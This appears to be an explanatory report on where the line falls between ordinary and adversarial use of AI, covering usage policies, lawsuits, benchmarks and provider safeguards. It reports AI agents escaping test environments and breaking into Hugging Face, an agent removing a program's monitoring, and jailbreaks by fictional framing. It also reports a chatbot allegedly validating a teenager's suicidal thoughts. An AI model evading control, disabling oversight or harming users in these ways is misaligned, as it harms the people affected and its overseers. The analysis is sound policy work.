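| Anything that carries the required content | Spam that has to deliver an advertisement | A jailbreak that has to ask for the forbidden information |
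| Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition | Any text that makes a company's chatbot say something shameful |

Much of the research dealt with the first row, where the attacker has the least freedom. A popular example was a subtly altered stop sign that a self-driving car misread. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that a vandal could put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes no expertise and always works. Signs also blow over in the wind, so the car has to cope with a missing sign whatever the cause.

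In a *test set attack*, the simplest kind the paper describes, someone submits an ordinary, unmodified input and hopes the model gets it wrong. The paper gives examples from users of Not Hotdog, a phone app that decides whether a picture shows a hot dog. They fooled it with a traffic cone, a granola bar and a dachshund in a hot-dog costume, presumably without any training in machine learning. A photograph of a traffic cone is ordinary, but it becomes an attack when somebody submits it to fool the app. This stretches the definition slightly, because the attacker chose the input instead of designing it.

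Deciding who counts as an attacker has practical consequences, since defences often make a model worse for everyone else. Suppose a defence gains G on each attack, loses L on each ordinary input, and attackers supply a share p of the inputs. The defence is worth having if:

p × G > (1 − p) × L

Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison in which a defended image classifier was better than an undefended one only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. To break even at that share, the defence must gain about 13 times as much on each attack as it loses on each ordinary input. A provider that counts novelists as attackers will overestimate how often attackers are present and may adopt defences that do its users more harm than good.

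### Permission and the Tay chatbot

A licensed penetration tester breaks into a client's network, with the client's consent, to find its weaknesses. A criminal might type the same commands without that consent. Authorisation distinguishes the two, and by the same test a stranger is adversarial if their email tries to direct someone else's mail assistant.

Authorisation is a poor test of whether a subscriber who jailbreaks a chatbot from their own paid account is using it adversarially, because the subscriber has every right to use the chat window. The test also has to specify whose permission counts. A penetration tester's client can permit an attack on its own network, but only the AI provider can permit the tester to get past the safeguards of the model they use for the job.

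In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot designed to imitate how young people chat, on Twitter, where anyone could talk to it. Tay posted racist and other offensive messages, and Microsoft suspended it and apologised. Peter Lee of Microsoft wrote: "A coordinated attack by a subset of people exploited a vulnerability in Tay." According to The Hacker News' *Microsoft says It's Deeply Sorry for Racist and Offensive Tweets* (2016), users reportedly obtained some of the messages by asking Tay to repeat what they had written, while other offensive replies were Tay's own. Microsoft deleted as many as 96,000 of Tay's tweets but did not say exactly what the vulnerability was.

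Nobody attacked Tay if an attack requires unauthorised use. People sent messages to an account that Microsoft had set up to receive them, and asking a chatbot to repeat a sentence is not unusual. Lee's description makes sense only as a claim about intent and coordination. It fits the users who dictated slurs to make them appear under Microsoft's name.

The description fits Tay's own offensive replies less well. Microsoft had designed Tay to learn from the people who talked to it, so earlier users may have contributed to those replies. But Microsoft chose to let a public chatbot learn from strangers, and calling the whole episode an attack draws attention away from that choice.

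### Harm without an attacker, and attacks without harm

A test based on harm is useful because a company can often inspect the result. It correctly flags an email that gets an assistant to send a signed contract to a thief. But it also flags the job in which an OpenAI agent removed a program's monitoring, even though no attacker was involved.

The test also misses failed attacks. Trajectory Labs' injection attempts all failed, so by this test none of them was adversarial, even though testers wrote them as attacks. A provider that waited for harm would learn about an attacker only after an attack succeeded. When the system's output is a written answer, the provider might never find out, because the harm depends on what the reader does later, where the provider can't see it.

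### Breach of policy and the claim that the Times "hacked" ChatGPT

Comparing a use with a written policy catches fraudsters who politely make ordinary-looking requests for help that providers forbid. The test's weakness is that the provider writes the rules, sometimes on matters where it has a stake. A lawsuit between The New York Times and OpenAI illustrates this problem.

The Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for training models on millions of its articles without permission. It submitted as evidence 100 examples in which OpenAI's GPT-4 had apparently reproduced several paragraphs of Times journalism. In a motion filed on February 26, 2024, OpenAI (2024) claimed that "the Times paid someone to hack OpenAI's products". OpenAI said this person needed tens of thousands of attempts, exploited a bug, and used "deceptive prompts" that included parts of the articles. It also argued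 that "normal people do not use OpenAI's products in this way" and cited its terms of use, which prohibited extracting data.

These reasons combine unusual form, intent and breach of policy, but OpenAI did not accuse the New York Times of breaking any anti-hacking law, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Says New York Times ‘Hacked’ ChatGPT to Build Copyright Lawsuit* (2024). Ian Crosby, a lawyer for the Times, replied that the newspaper was simply using OpenAI's products to look for evidence of copying.

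In a brief of March 11, which TorrentFreak (2024) quotes, the Times called the hacking claim "as irrelevant as it is false" and said it had prompted GPT-4 with the first few words or sentences of its articles. It argued that it had to do this because OpenAI does not disclose what it trains its models on.

The Times and OpenAI therefore agree that the prompts contained text from the articles, but disagree about whether that makes the use an attack. If breaking a rule against extracting data is enough, then any outsider who checks a model for copied text is an attacker, even one trying to find out whether the provider broke the law. The Times's lawsuit against OpenAI doesn't by itself make the newspaper's prompts an attack on the model.

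OpenAI's better argument, from a brief it filed in October 2026, is that copying is rare in normal use. According to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026), the company's expert found 24 verbatim reproductions in a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations, or about 1 in 830,000. OpenAI also says the Times needed at least 20,000 attempts to get its 100 examples. If those were all of the Times's successes, its success rate was at most 1 in 200.

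The two rates are only roughly comparable, because one counts conversations and the other counts attempts, and they probably involve different models. Both can be accurate, since most people in the sample were presumably not looking for newspaper articles and the Times was. The lower rate supports OpenAI's claim that copying is rare in ordinary use, but it would still mean about 1,200 reproductions in a billion conversations. The higher rate supports the claim that the model had memorised the text, which a person can establish only by looking for it.

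The court has not yet decided the main issue. The suit is now part of a group of about a dozen before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the parties asked Stein to rule without a trial on whether training on copyrighted works is *fair use*, a US legal doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. The US Justice Department has backed OpenAI, according to ABC News' *Trump administration backs OpenAI in New York Times' copyright case* (2026).

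The publishers have asked Stein to deny OpenAI's and Microsoft's motions, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026). On November 6, Stein accepted 56 briefs from outside parties. Both sides have finished their written arguments in the book authors' case, which belongs to the same group. They were still waiting for a hearing date on November 24, according to The Authors Guild's *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026). The publishers' own motion covers only training, so the dispute over "hacking" has little bearing on it.

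### One request or sixteen million

A single prompt containing the first lines of an article could come from a reader who wants to find the rest. Tens of thousands of such prompts suggest that the sender is searching for something. A use can therefore look ordinary or adversarial depending on how much of it the provider examines at once.

Distillation is the clearest example. It means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. AI companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of distilling its model Claude without permission. It attributes over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 13 million to MiniMax.

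These figures add up to at least 16.55 million, which agrees with Anthropic's total of over 16 million. Across about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, that is an average of roughly 690 exchanges each, but usage varied widely. Anthropic says that Moonshot used hundreds of accounts, so even if it used 999, each would have averaged more than 3,400 exchanges. The report does not state how long the campaigns lasted, so we can't calculate a daily rate.

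One of Anthropic's examples is a prompt for Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. Anthropic acknowledges that this request may seem benign by itself, but the request became suspicious when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. Some accounts shared payment methods and sent their requests in synchronised patterns. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

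Some simple arithmetic explains why a pattern can reveal what a single request cannot. Suppose one account in 10,000 is distilling, and each of its requests is only 1.1 times as likely to come from a distiller as from an ordinary customer. After N requests, the odds that the account is distilling are:

odds = 1/9,999 × 1.1ᴺ

After one request, the probability is about 0.01%. It rises to 1.2% after 50 requests, 58% after 100 and 99.4% after 150. If the distiller sends those 150 requests from 150 accounts, each account remains at about 0.01% until the provider links them through evidence such as shared payment methods or synchronised timing.

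The calculation treats every request as independent evidence, which can make honest customers look guilty. If a company runs the same template 150 times a day, the runs after the first few give the provider little new information, but a naive detector would count each one as new evidence. Each larger unit of analysis can wrongly implicate honest customers in its own way.

| Unit examined | Possible sign of an attack | Ordinary use that looks similar |
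|---|---|---|
| One request | A forbidden question inside a story | A novelist's poisoning scene |
| One conversation | A new wording after every refusal | The same novelist trying to get past a mistaken refusal |
| One account | Thousands of attempts to extract a text | A publisher checking for copies of its own work |
| Many accounts | The same narrow prompt at coordinated times | A class or company sharing a template |

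The verdicts can also conflict. Anthropic describes a reseller's network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. If one of those customers only wanted help with a spreadsheet, that request would be ordinary, even though the account was fraudulent and the network served an extraction campaign. Blocking the account could be justified, but counting the spreadsheet request as an attack would be wrong.

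Outsiders can do little to check these accusations. Anthropic says it identified the three companies partly by matching internet addresses and request records, but it did not publish the records. It also competes with them, and it used the report to argue for US export controls on chips. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the story.

If Anthropic identified the companies correctly, the fake accounts and the breach of its regional restrictions are clear grounds for calling the access unauthorised. Training on the outputs is more debatable. The Times likewise objects that OpenAI trained models on its text without permission, which OpenAI defends as fair use. The cases differ in how the companies obtained the text, but each complaint comes from the company whose work was used.

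### How a benchmark draws the line

Testers must define what they are counting before they can compare models. *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*, from the AI benchmarking industry group MLCommons, defines a jailbreak by the user's intent to circumvent safety constraints. An automated test has no user whose intent can be examined, so MLCommons' benchmark identifies jailbreaks by the form of the input instead.

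The test has three steps. MLCommons first measures how safely a model responds to a standard set of prompts. It then applies a fixed collection of jailbreak techniques, such as role-playing, misdirection and encoding. Finally, the same automated evaluator scores both sets of answers, and the difference is the *Resilience Gap*:

Resilience Gap = safety score without attack − safety score under attack

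In draft version 0.5, 35 of 39 text models received a lower safety grade under attack, and the average score for text models fell by 19.81 percentage points. The average for five models that accept both text and images fell by 25.27 points. MLCommons describes every model as compromised, although four text models did not drop a grade.

The test measures how much disguising a request improves an attacker's chances of success. It doesn't separate well-meaning users from malicious ones, because the baseline also includes requests about hazards such as violent crime. A novelist whose scene resembles a role-playing jailbreak would fall under the attack condition, while a fraudster who asks politely would count as "no attack".

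A smaller gap does not necessarily mean a safer model. A model that falls from 95% to 75% has a gap of 20 points, while one that falls from 60% to 55% has a gap of 5, but the first is safer in both conditions. A model that refuses everything has no gap. Buyers therefore need both scores and a measure of how often the model refuses harmless requests.

The gap also depends on how good the attacks are. An attacker who is free to choose what to send can always send the plain request, so a sufficiently capable one should never do worse than the baseline. If a model scored higher under attack than at baseline, the jailbreaks were probably poor. Gilmer and colleagues call this *hardness inversion* and treat it as a sign that the test is incomplete.

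Even after thorough testing against known attacks, we may know little about how a system will handle new ones. Gilmer and colleagues tested a defended model for recognising handwritten digits that had withstood many attempts to fool it with small pixel changes. They drew a line across each image at a random angle, which left the digit readable, and typically found an error within about six tries.

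## What do providers' usage policies forbid, and do they make the user responsible?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each publish a *usage policy*, a set of rules on what people may do with their models. Some rules forbid a topic, such as sexual content about children. Others forbid a purpose, such as fraud, or a method, such as jailbreaking. Users who break a rule can lose their accounts. Courts have barely begun to consider whether breaking a rule also makes users responsible for any harm that follows.

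### Topics, purposes and methods

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), Anthropic's *Usage Policy* and Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) differ on much, but they agree on the worst cases. All three ban child sexual abuse material, help with terrorism or self-harm, fraud, attacks on other people's computers, and intimate images of people who have not consented.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
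|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Bans development, procurement and use | Bans design, production and testing | No separate ban, but bans violence and illegal activity |
| Sexual content about adults | Bans sexual violence and non-consensual content | Bans all explicit content | Bans content made for pornography or sexual gratification |
| Politics | Bans campaigning, lobbying and election interference | Bans deception and voter suppression | Bans misleading claims about democratic processes, if meant to deceive |
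| Getting past safeguards | Bans "circumventing our safeguards" | Bans intentionally bypassing guardrails without authorisation | Bans "circumvention of abuse protections or safety filters" |
| Training other models on outputs | Bans it for models meant as substitutes | Bans it without authorisation | Not in this policy |

An output can be undesired by one provider's standard and acceptable by another's. For example, a campaign worker who asks for help with an honest leaflet breaks OpenAI's rules but not Anthropic's. An erotic story about two consenting adults breaks Anthropic's rules and probably Google's, but OpenAI's list does not forbid it.

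Many rules depend on the user's purpose. Anthropic forbids users from searching for weaknesses in a computer system unless they own it or have permission to test it. OpenAI bans academic dishonesty, so a student may ask for an essay on the French Revolution but may not hand it in as their own work. Users can apply such rules more easily than providers can, because users know what they want the output for.

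Rules about method apply whatever the topic, so the curious teenager with a copied jailbreak breaks all three policies even if the answer is harmless. OpenAI also bans "unsolicited safety testing", which covers a well-meaning outsider who looks for weaknesses without being asked. It is less clear whether a novelist breaks the rules by rewording a scene after a mistaken refusal. Anthropic's rule covers only intentional bypassing, and the company says that running into a block does not by itself indicate a violation, but it doesn't say whether rewording the request does.

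The wording of these rules also adds to the confusion over "prompt injection". Anthropic gives it as an example of how users bypass guardrails, and so does Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, a help page on enforcement. Neither example involves a third party planting text for someone else's assistant to read.

### A policy for a model that anyone can download

Some companies release a model's *weights*, the numbers set by training, so that other people can run the model on their own computers. Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy* covers a family of medical models released this way, as well as modified versions of them. It bans using the models to practice medicine or law without a license, and it bans attempts to "override or circumvent safety filters".

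The rules for a downloaded model resemble those for a hosted chatbot, but Google has less power to enforce them. When someone breaks the rules on a hosted product, Google can send a warning and, after repeated violations, restrict the user's account. A downloaded model keeps working even if the account is restricted, and whoever downloaded it can leave out a separate filter. The policy therefore works mainly as a licence condition, and Google would have to discover a breach before it could take the user to court.

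### Exceptions for research and approved customers

Each provider allows some uses that its rules would otherwise forbid. Google may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or where substantial benefits to the public outweigh the harm. Google added this language in December 2024 and told users in *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* that the update added no new prohibitions. A novelist might well qualify for an exception, but the policy gives no way to find out in advance.

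OpenAI grants exceptions to partners case by case, based on who the partner is, what it plans to do and which safeguards are in place. Each exception covers only that partner and that use. This gives a hospital or government agency more certainty than Google's clause, but it is little help to someone working alone.

Anthropic's usage policy requires no approval for security work on a system whose owner has agreed to it, although Anthropic's safeguards may still block the work. People who do such work can apply to the Cyber Verification Program for adjusted safeguards, and a similar programme covers the life sciences. Anthropic may also write different restrictions into contracts with certain government customers, if it judges that those restrictions and the safeguards are adequate. Whether a request is a breach can therefore depend on the customer's contract.

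### What has changed since 2025

Providers have often changed what they count as misuse. In February 2021 OpenAI did not permit tools that wrote tweets or Instagram posts. Until November 2022 developers also had to register their applications with OpenAI, which then switched to monitoring for violations. OpenAI already required advance approval for national security and intelligence purposes, and the policy that took effect on November 20, 2026 extends that requirement to law enforcement and to companies that resell direct access to its models.

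Much of the opening list of bans is unchanged from OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), though OpenAI has reworded the ban on tailored advice that requires a licence. The new version has much more detail on distillation. Customers may not use OpenAI's outputs to train a substitute for its models, or use its models to grade or filter the training data for one, even if somebody else does the training. OpenAI argues that distillation can transfer a model's abilities without its safeguards, but the rule also protects OpenAI from competitors.

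Anthropic's August 2025 *Usage policy update* described the company's high-risk requirements as rules for consumer-facing uses. The current policy, which the tracker ConductAtlas dates to November 12, 2026, applies them to anyone who uses Claude for certain recommendations, such as a diagnosis or a hiring decision. A qualified person must review the recommendation and remains responsible for it. If Claude controls machinery that could injure someone, the machinery must have speed or force limits that do not depend on the model.

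Anthropic also makes users responsible for ensuring that the agents they build or deploy follow its policy, including when those agents use tools. Suppose a stranger's email tricks a company's mail assistant into sending phishing messages. Read literally, the clause makes the company responsible, even though its staff did nothing unusual and nobody can yet guarantee that a model will resist such tricks. But the company chose what the assistant could do without approval, so the clause gives it a reason to limit those permissions.

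### What a model should do when it cannot know who is asking

Usage policies set out what people may do. Providers also publish documents describing how their models should behave, and these must cover requests whose purpose the model cannot check.

The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, from May 2024, gives the example of a user who asks for tips on getting away with shoplifting. The model should refuse. If the user then claims to own a small shop and asks which shoplifting methods to look out for, the model should answer, even though a thief could have written the same message. OpenAI reasoned that refusing would hurt honest shopkeepers and do little to stop a thief who knew how to rephrase a question. The model should assume the best intentions, and OpenAI should deal with malicious users by other means, such as its usage policies.

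The version of Anthropic's constitution published in January 2026 suggests that Claude imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message in a given context, and ask which way of responding would be best overall. Anthropic thinks some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer. It considers other tasks fine even if most senders mean harm, because they could do little damage with the answer.

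Anthropic gives no formula, but the reasoning amounts to a comparison. Let p be the share of senders who would misuse the answer, B the average benefit to everyone else, and H the average extra harm that each misuser could do because of it. The model should answer if:

(1 − p) × B > p × H

Suppose 1,000 people ask which common medicines are dangerous together, and 10 of them are poisoners. The other 990 each gain 1 unit of benefit by avoiding an accident. The packaging already carries most of these warnings, so the answer gives each poisoner only a small *capability gain* over the tools they already had. If this adds 5 units of harm per poisoner, the total benefit is 990 and the total harm is 50, so the model should answer. Now suppose the request is for a way to make a virus spread faster, and a misuser could do 10 million units of extra harm. Even with one misuser in a million, the expected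 harm is 10 units per request, ten times the benefit.

Gilmer and colleagues' comparison of image classifiers leads to nearly the same calculation, in which a defence is worthwhile only if attackers are common enough. Both calculations have the same weakness, since someone has to estimate p, and the estimate can go out of date. If a jailbreak disguised as a bedtime story spreads on a forum, most people sending that wording may soon be trying to get past the safeguards, even if the first person to write it wanted a bedtime story.

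The sender's words can change the estimate too. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude should help someone reset the password to an online bank account, but not if the person says the account is their grandmother's and they want to steal from it. A thief who doesn't mention the plan to steal will probably get help.

Whether a model answers a request is therefore a poor guide to whether the policy permits it. The poisoner who asks about medicines breaks the usage policy even though the model answers as its provider intended. The novelist may get a refusal without having broken any rule.

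### A contract between two parties

Users accept a provider's policy when they sign up. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) make the usage policy part of the contract between the user and the company. If a user breaks the policy, Anthropic can limit or end their access. It could also sue for breach of contract, though suing an individual user over a jailbreak would rarely be worth the cost.

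A contract generally binds only the people who agreed to it. Suppose a fraudster uses a chatbot to write a convincing letter and a pensioner loses her savings. The fraudster has broken the provider's usage policy, but the pensioner never agreed to that policy, so it cannot take away any claim she has against the provider. At most, the provider can use it to help persuade a court that the fraudster deserves more of the blame.

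### Is a jailbreak a computer crime?

Providers could also try to use anti-hacking law. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids people from accessing a computer without authorisation, or from exceeding their authorisation to obtain information they are not entitled to. The Act clearly applies to a thief who logs in with a stolen password, but it is unsettled whether it applies to a subscriber who types a jailbreak into their own chat window.

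The leading case is *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), in which a police sergeant took money to look up a licence plate in a database he was allowed to use for work. The Supreme Court ruled that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to the information and a bad motive did not change that. The Court compared authorisation to a gate that is either up or down. It did not decide whether only a technical barrier can act as the gate or a written policy can too.

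A prosecutor could argue that a safeguard is such a gate and that a jailbreak is a way around it. A defence lawyer could reply that the provider lets subscribers type whatever they like, and that refusal, unlike a password check, is a learned tendency that varies with wording. It is also unclear what information the user has wrongly obtained, except in obvious cases such as a prompt that draws out another customer's files. When the model composes a recipe for a drug, no such document was behind a gate beforehand.

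The case against a stranger who plants instructions in an email is stronger than the case against a subscriber, because the stranger has no right to use the recipient's mailbox. For subscribers, the uncertainty affects well-meaning researchers as well as criminals.

### Foreseeable misuse in EU law

European law has a more developed way of dividing responsibility between a product's makers and users. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines a system's *intended purpose* as the use its provider intends. Evidence of that intent includes the provider's instructions, technical documentation, advertisements and sales statements. A provider that advertises a chatbot as a health adviser would therefore have trouble relying on a line in its terms that forbids medical use.

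*Reasonably foreseeable misuse* is use that departs from a system's intended purpose but may result from reasonably predictable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. Suppose a company sells a program for ranking job applications and instructs recruiters to read every one, but a busy recruiter reads only the top ten. This is misuse that the company could have predicted. Providers of high-risk systems, which include hiring tools, must assess the risks of both proper use and such misuse. They must reduce those risks by design where they can, so an instruction in the manual may not be enough.

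These duties are not yet in force for most systems. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them. Under their agreement, the duties begin in December 2027 for uses such as hiring and in August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. General-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude, have had their own rules since August 2025. Providers of the most powerful models must test them against attack and reduce large-scale risks.

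The Act can also shift responsibility to a customer. If a company turns a general chatbot into a hiring tool, the law treats that company as the provider of a high-risk system. The original provider normally has to supply it with documentation, but a published prohibition removes that duty if it clearly specifies that customers must not turn the system into a high-risk one.

The AI Act regulates how companies behave, while the EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024) deals with compensation. It treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. Damage can include medically recognised psychological harm. The new rules cover products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, and the 1985 directive still governs older ones. Providers replace their models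 so often that the new rules should soon cover the main chatbots.

A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts must take its reasonably foreseeable use into account. According to the directive's introductory text, this includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as the predictable behaviour of children, and a warning alone cannot make a defective product safe. The maker cannot exclude its liability to the injured person by contract, but a court can reduce or refuse compensation if that person was partly at fault. If a third party contributed to the damage, for instance by exploiting a security flaw, the maker still owes the victim the full amount.

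A usage policy therefore protects a provider more against some claimants than others. A provider could argue that a user who was hurt after deliberately defeating a safeguard should receive less compensation. That argument fails against the pensioner who received the fraudulent letter, because she did nothing wrong. But she would still have to show that the chatbot was defective, and the directive does not cover purely financial losses.

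### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. That August, his parents sued OpenAI in the San Francisco Superior Court. According to a summary by the law firm Anderson Kill, they allege that their son confided in ChatGPT and that it validated his suicidal thoughts and gave him explicit technical information about methods. They claim that OpenAI was negligent and that ChatGPT was a defective product. The second claim is based on *strict liability*, which does not require proof of carelessness. As *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains, the family argues that ChatGPT did not perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect.

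The complaint cites OpenAI's Model Spec, which instructed ChatGPT both to refuse requests about self-harm and to assume the best intentions. The family argues that the second instruction undermined the first. They also allege that OpenAI's monitoring systems had flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content, and that ChatGPT itself had told him it could discuss suicide for "writing or world-building". He then presented requests as being for a story.

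In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI called the death a tragedy but said that his full chat history showed ChatGPT had not caused it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). It said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it his suicidal thoughts began years before he used it. OpenAI also argued that his misuse of ChatGPT had contributed to the harm. Its terms barred people under 18 from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent, and barred everyone from using it for self-harm or bypassing its protective measures.

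The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT in the way the company had programmed it to behave. If the chatbot did suggest the fictional framing, this reply is strong, since a user can hardly be the only one at fault for accepting a product's suggestion.

No ruling reported so far decides who is right. At the end of January 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy ordered the California cases against OpenAI to proceed together. The court's order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), lists *Raine* among them. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) counts 12 cases and reports that Murphy put them on hold until a trial judge was assigned. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counts 13. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions as well as suicidal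 thoughts, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026).

The court may also have to decide whether strict liability applies to a chatbot's words at all. In 2025 a federal court in Florida considered a similar claim against Character.AI, whose app lets people talk to invented characters. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* reports that the court treated the app as a product only so far as the claims arose from defects in its design, and not from the ideas or expressions in it. Design and expression are hard to separate in a language model, because training determines what it is likely to write. A missing age check is clearly a matter of design, but a sympathetic reply that encourages someone in despair could be called design or expression.

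### Dividing the blame

Under California's standard jury instructions, a maker who blames an accident entirely on misuse has to prove that the misuse was so extraordinary that nobody could reasonably have foreseen it. OpenAI would find this hard to prove in *Raine*, because its own rules forbid using ChatGPT for self-harm, which shows that it expected someone to try.

Foreseeable misuse can still reduce what the maker pays. Since 1978, California courts have let juries divide fault between the maker of a defective product and the person it injured. Suppose someone removes the guard from a badly designed saw and suffers an injury with $1 million in damages. If the jury puts 30% of the fault on the user, the maker owes $700,000.

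There are good reasons to put some blame on users who break clear rules. A fraudster who asks a model for a letter knows what it is for and the provider does not, so the fraudster is in the best position to prevent the harm. Providers who had to pay for every misuse would also make their models refuse more, including legitimate requests from nurses and novelists. OpenAI makes a related argument about the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone.

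The argument is weaker when the user is a child or is in no state to weigh up a rule. Few people read the terms of service, and someone in despair is unlikely to be thinking about them. The provider can see which misuses keep recurring and can change the product for everyone at once, just as engineers put a guard on a saw even though the manual tells people to keep their fingers away.

A product isn't defective just because its maker can foresee a misuse; the maker of an ordinary kitchen knife can foresee a stabbing. Under one of California's two tests for a defective design, the jury weighs the danger against the cost and drawbacks of a safer alternative. For a chatbot, the drawbacks would include wrongly refusing harmless requests. OpenAI's later improvement in its suicide tests suggests that a safer design was feasible by late 2025. The improvement is weaker evidence of what was feasible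 in April and cannot show what a different answer would have changed for one person.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over incidents that included its agents' July break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched the agents itself and no customer had broken a usage policy, so the company has no user to share the blame with, and the dispute is about what it should have expected.

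The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI knew its models could carry out cyberattacks and behaved unpredictably, yet tested them without the safeguards it puts on public models, in an environment they could escape from. It also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had already got out. The complaint cites the company's own warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks, which go back nearly a decade, and its admission to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

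California claims that OpenAI created a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with rights that the public shares. It also claims that OpenAI broke the state's unfair competition law, partly by misleading people about how carefully it tested its models. The California Attorney General's announcement of the suit, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), objected that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. The state wants financial penalties and a court order to stop the risky activities.

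No court has tested these allegations. The figure of 80 is hard to interpret without knowing what OpenAI counted as losing control and how many tests it ran. Knowing that agents sometimes misbehave is also different from foreseeing that hundreds of them would attack another company together. The earlier escapes would help to show that OpenAI could foresee such an attack if California can prove that OpenAI had noticed them.

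OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). This is a fair complaint about whom the state chose to sue, but it may hurt OpenAI's defence on foreseeability more than it helps. If every laboratory had identified the problem, OpenAI had reason to expect it.

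## How do providers enforce a boundary when they cannot see intent?

A provider that can foresee misuse still has to prevent it without knowing who means harm. A security consultant and a criminal may ask for the same break-in tool in the same words. Providers therefore combine safeguards that rely on different evidence, since none is dependable alone.

Anthropic published an unusually detailed account of its safeguards for Claude Fable 5, a model it released to the public in June 2026. Besides refusal training and safety classifiers, Anthropic uses offline monitoring to find patterns of misuse after the fact, and access controls to limit who can use a model.

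| Safeguard | Evidence it uses | When it acts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The context | While the model writes | A change of wording can defeat it |
| Safety classifier | The request and the answer | Before or during the answer | It cannot tell who is asking |
| Offline monitoring | Records from one account or many | Afterwards | A harmful answer may already have gone out |
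| Access controls | The user's identity, employer and account security | Before the first request | They don't reveal what the user wants this time |

Suppose refusal training stops nine in ten harmful requests, and a classifier stops 99% of those that get past it. Only one harmful request in 1,000 then succeeds. But the 99% figure assumes that the classifier does as well on these requests as on any others. Attackers will have carefully disguised many of them, so the classifier will probably do worse.

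### Four categories of cybersecurity request

Cybersecurity is especially hard to police because much of it is *dual use*, meaning it has both legitimate and harmful uses. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic restricted Mythos 5 to selected organisations. It gave Fable 5 stricter classifiers so that everyone could use the model's other abilities.

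Those classifiers sort cybersecurity requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Reason for the placement | Intended response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, phishing that delivers malware | Helps attackers far more than defenders | Block all |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models would miss | Professionals do this daily, but it imitates a real attack | Block until Anthropic can better identify trustworthy users |
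| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find, testing web encryption for research | Tends to help defence more than offence | Allow many, but block a large share as a precaution |
| Benign use | Secure coding, analysing logs, taking malware apart to see how it works | Improves security with little chance of abuse | Allow |

Some of the classifications are debatable. Defenders regularly practise a few of the prohibited activities, such as evading antivirus software to test it. Anthropic prohibits them anyway because they are common in real attacks and can do great harm. It also treats taking malware apart as benign but debugging it as prohibited, so a researcher who has to get a broken sample running before studying it could be doing something prohibited.

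For high-risk dual use, Anthropic says the difference between a legitimate case and a harmful one lies in "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". A classifier that reads only the conversation can't check either.

The risk category for finding a software flaw depends on what other models can do. Anthropic wants Fable 5 to find flaws that many available models could find, because defenders can then fix them. It tries to stop the model from finding very complex flaws that usually only top experts could identify. A flaw can therefore move from the high-risk category to the low-risk one when a competitor releases a better model. The distinction is also awkward to enforce, since a request to look for flaws in a file doesn't reveal how well hidden they are. A classifier may be unable to categorize the request until the model has begun to answer.

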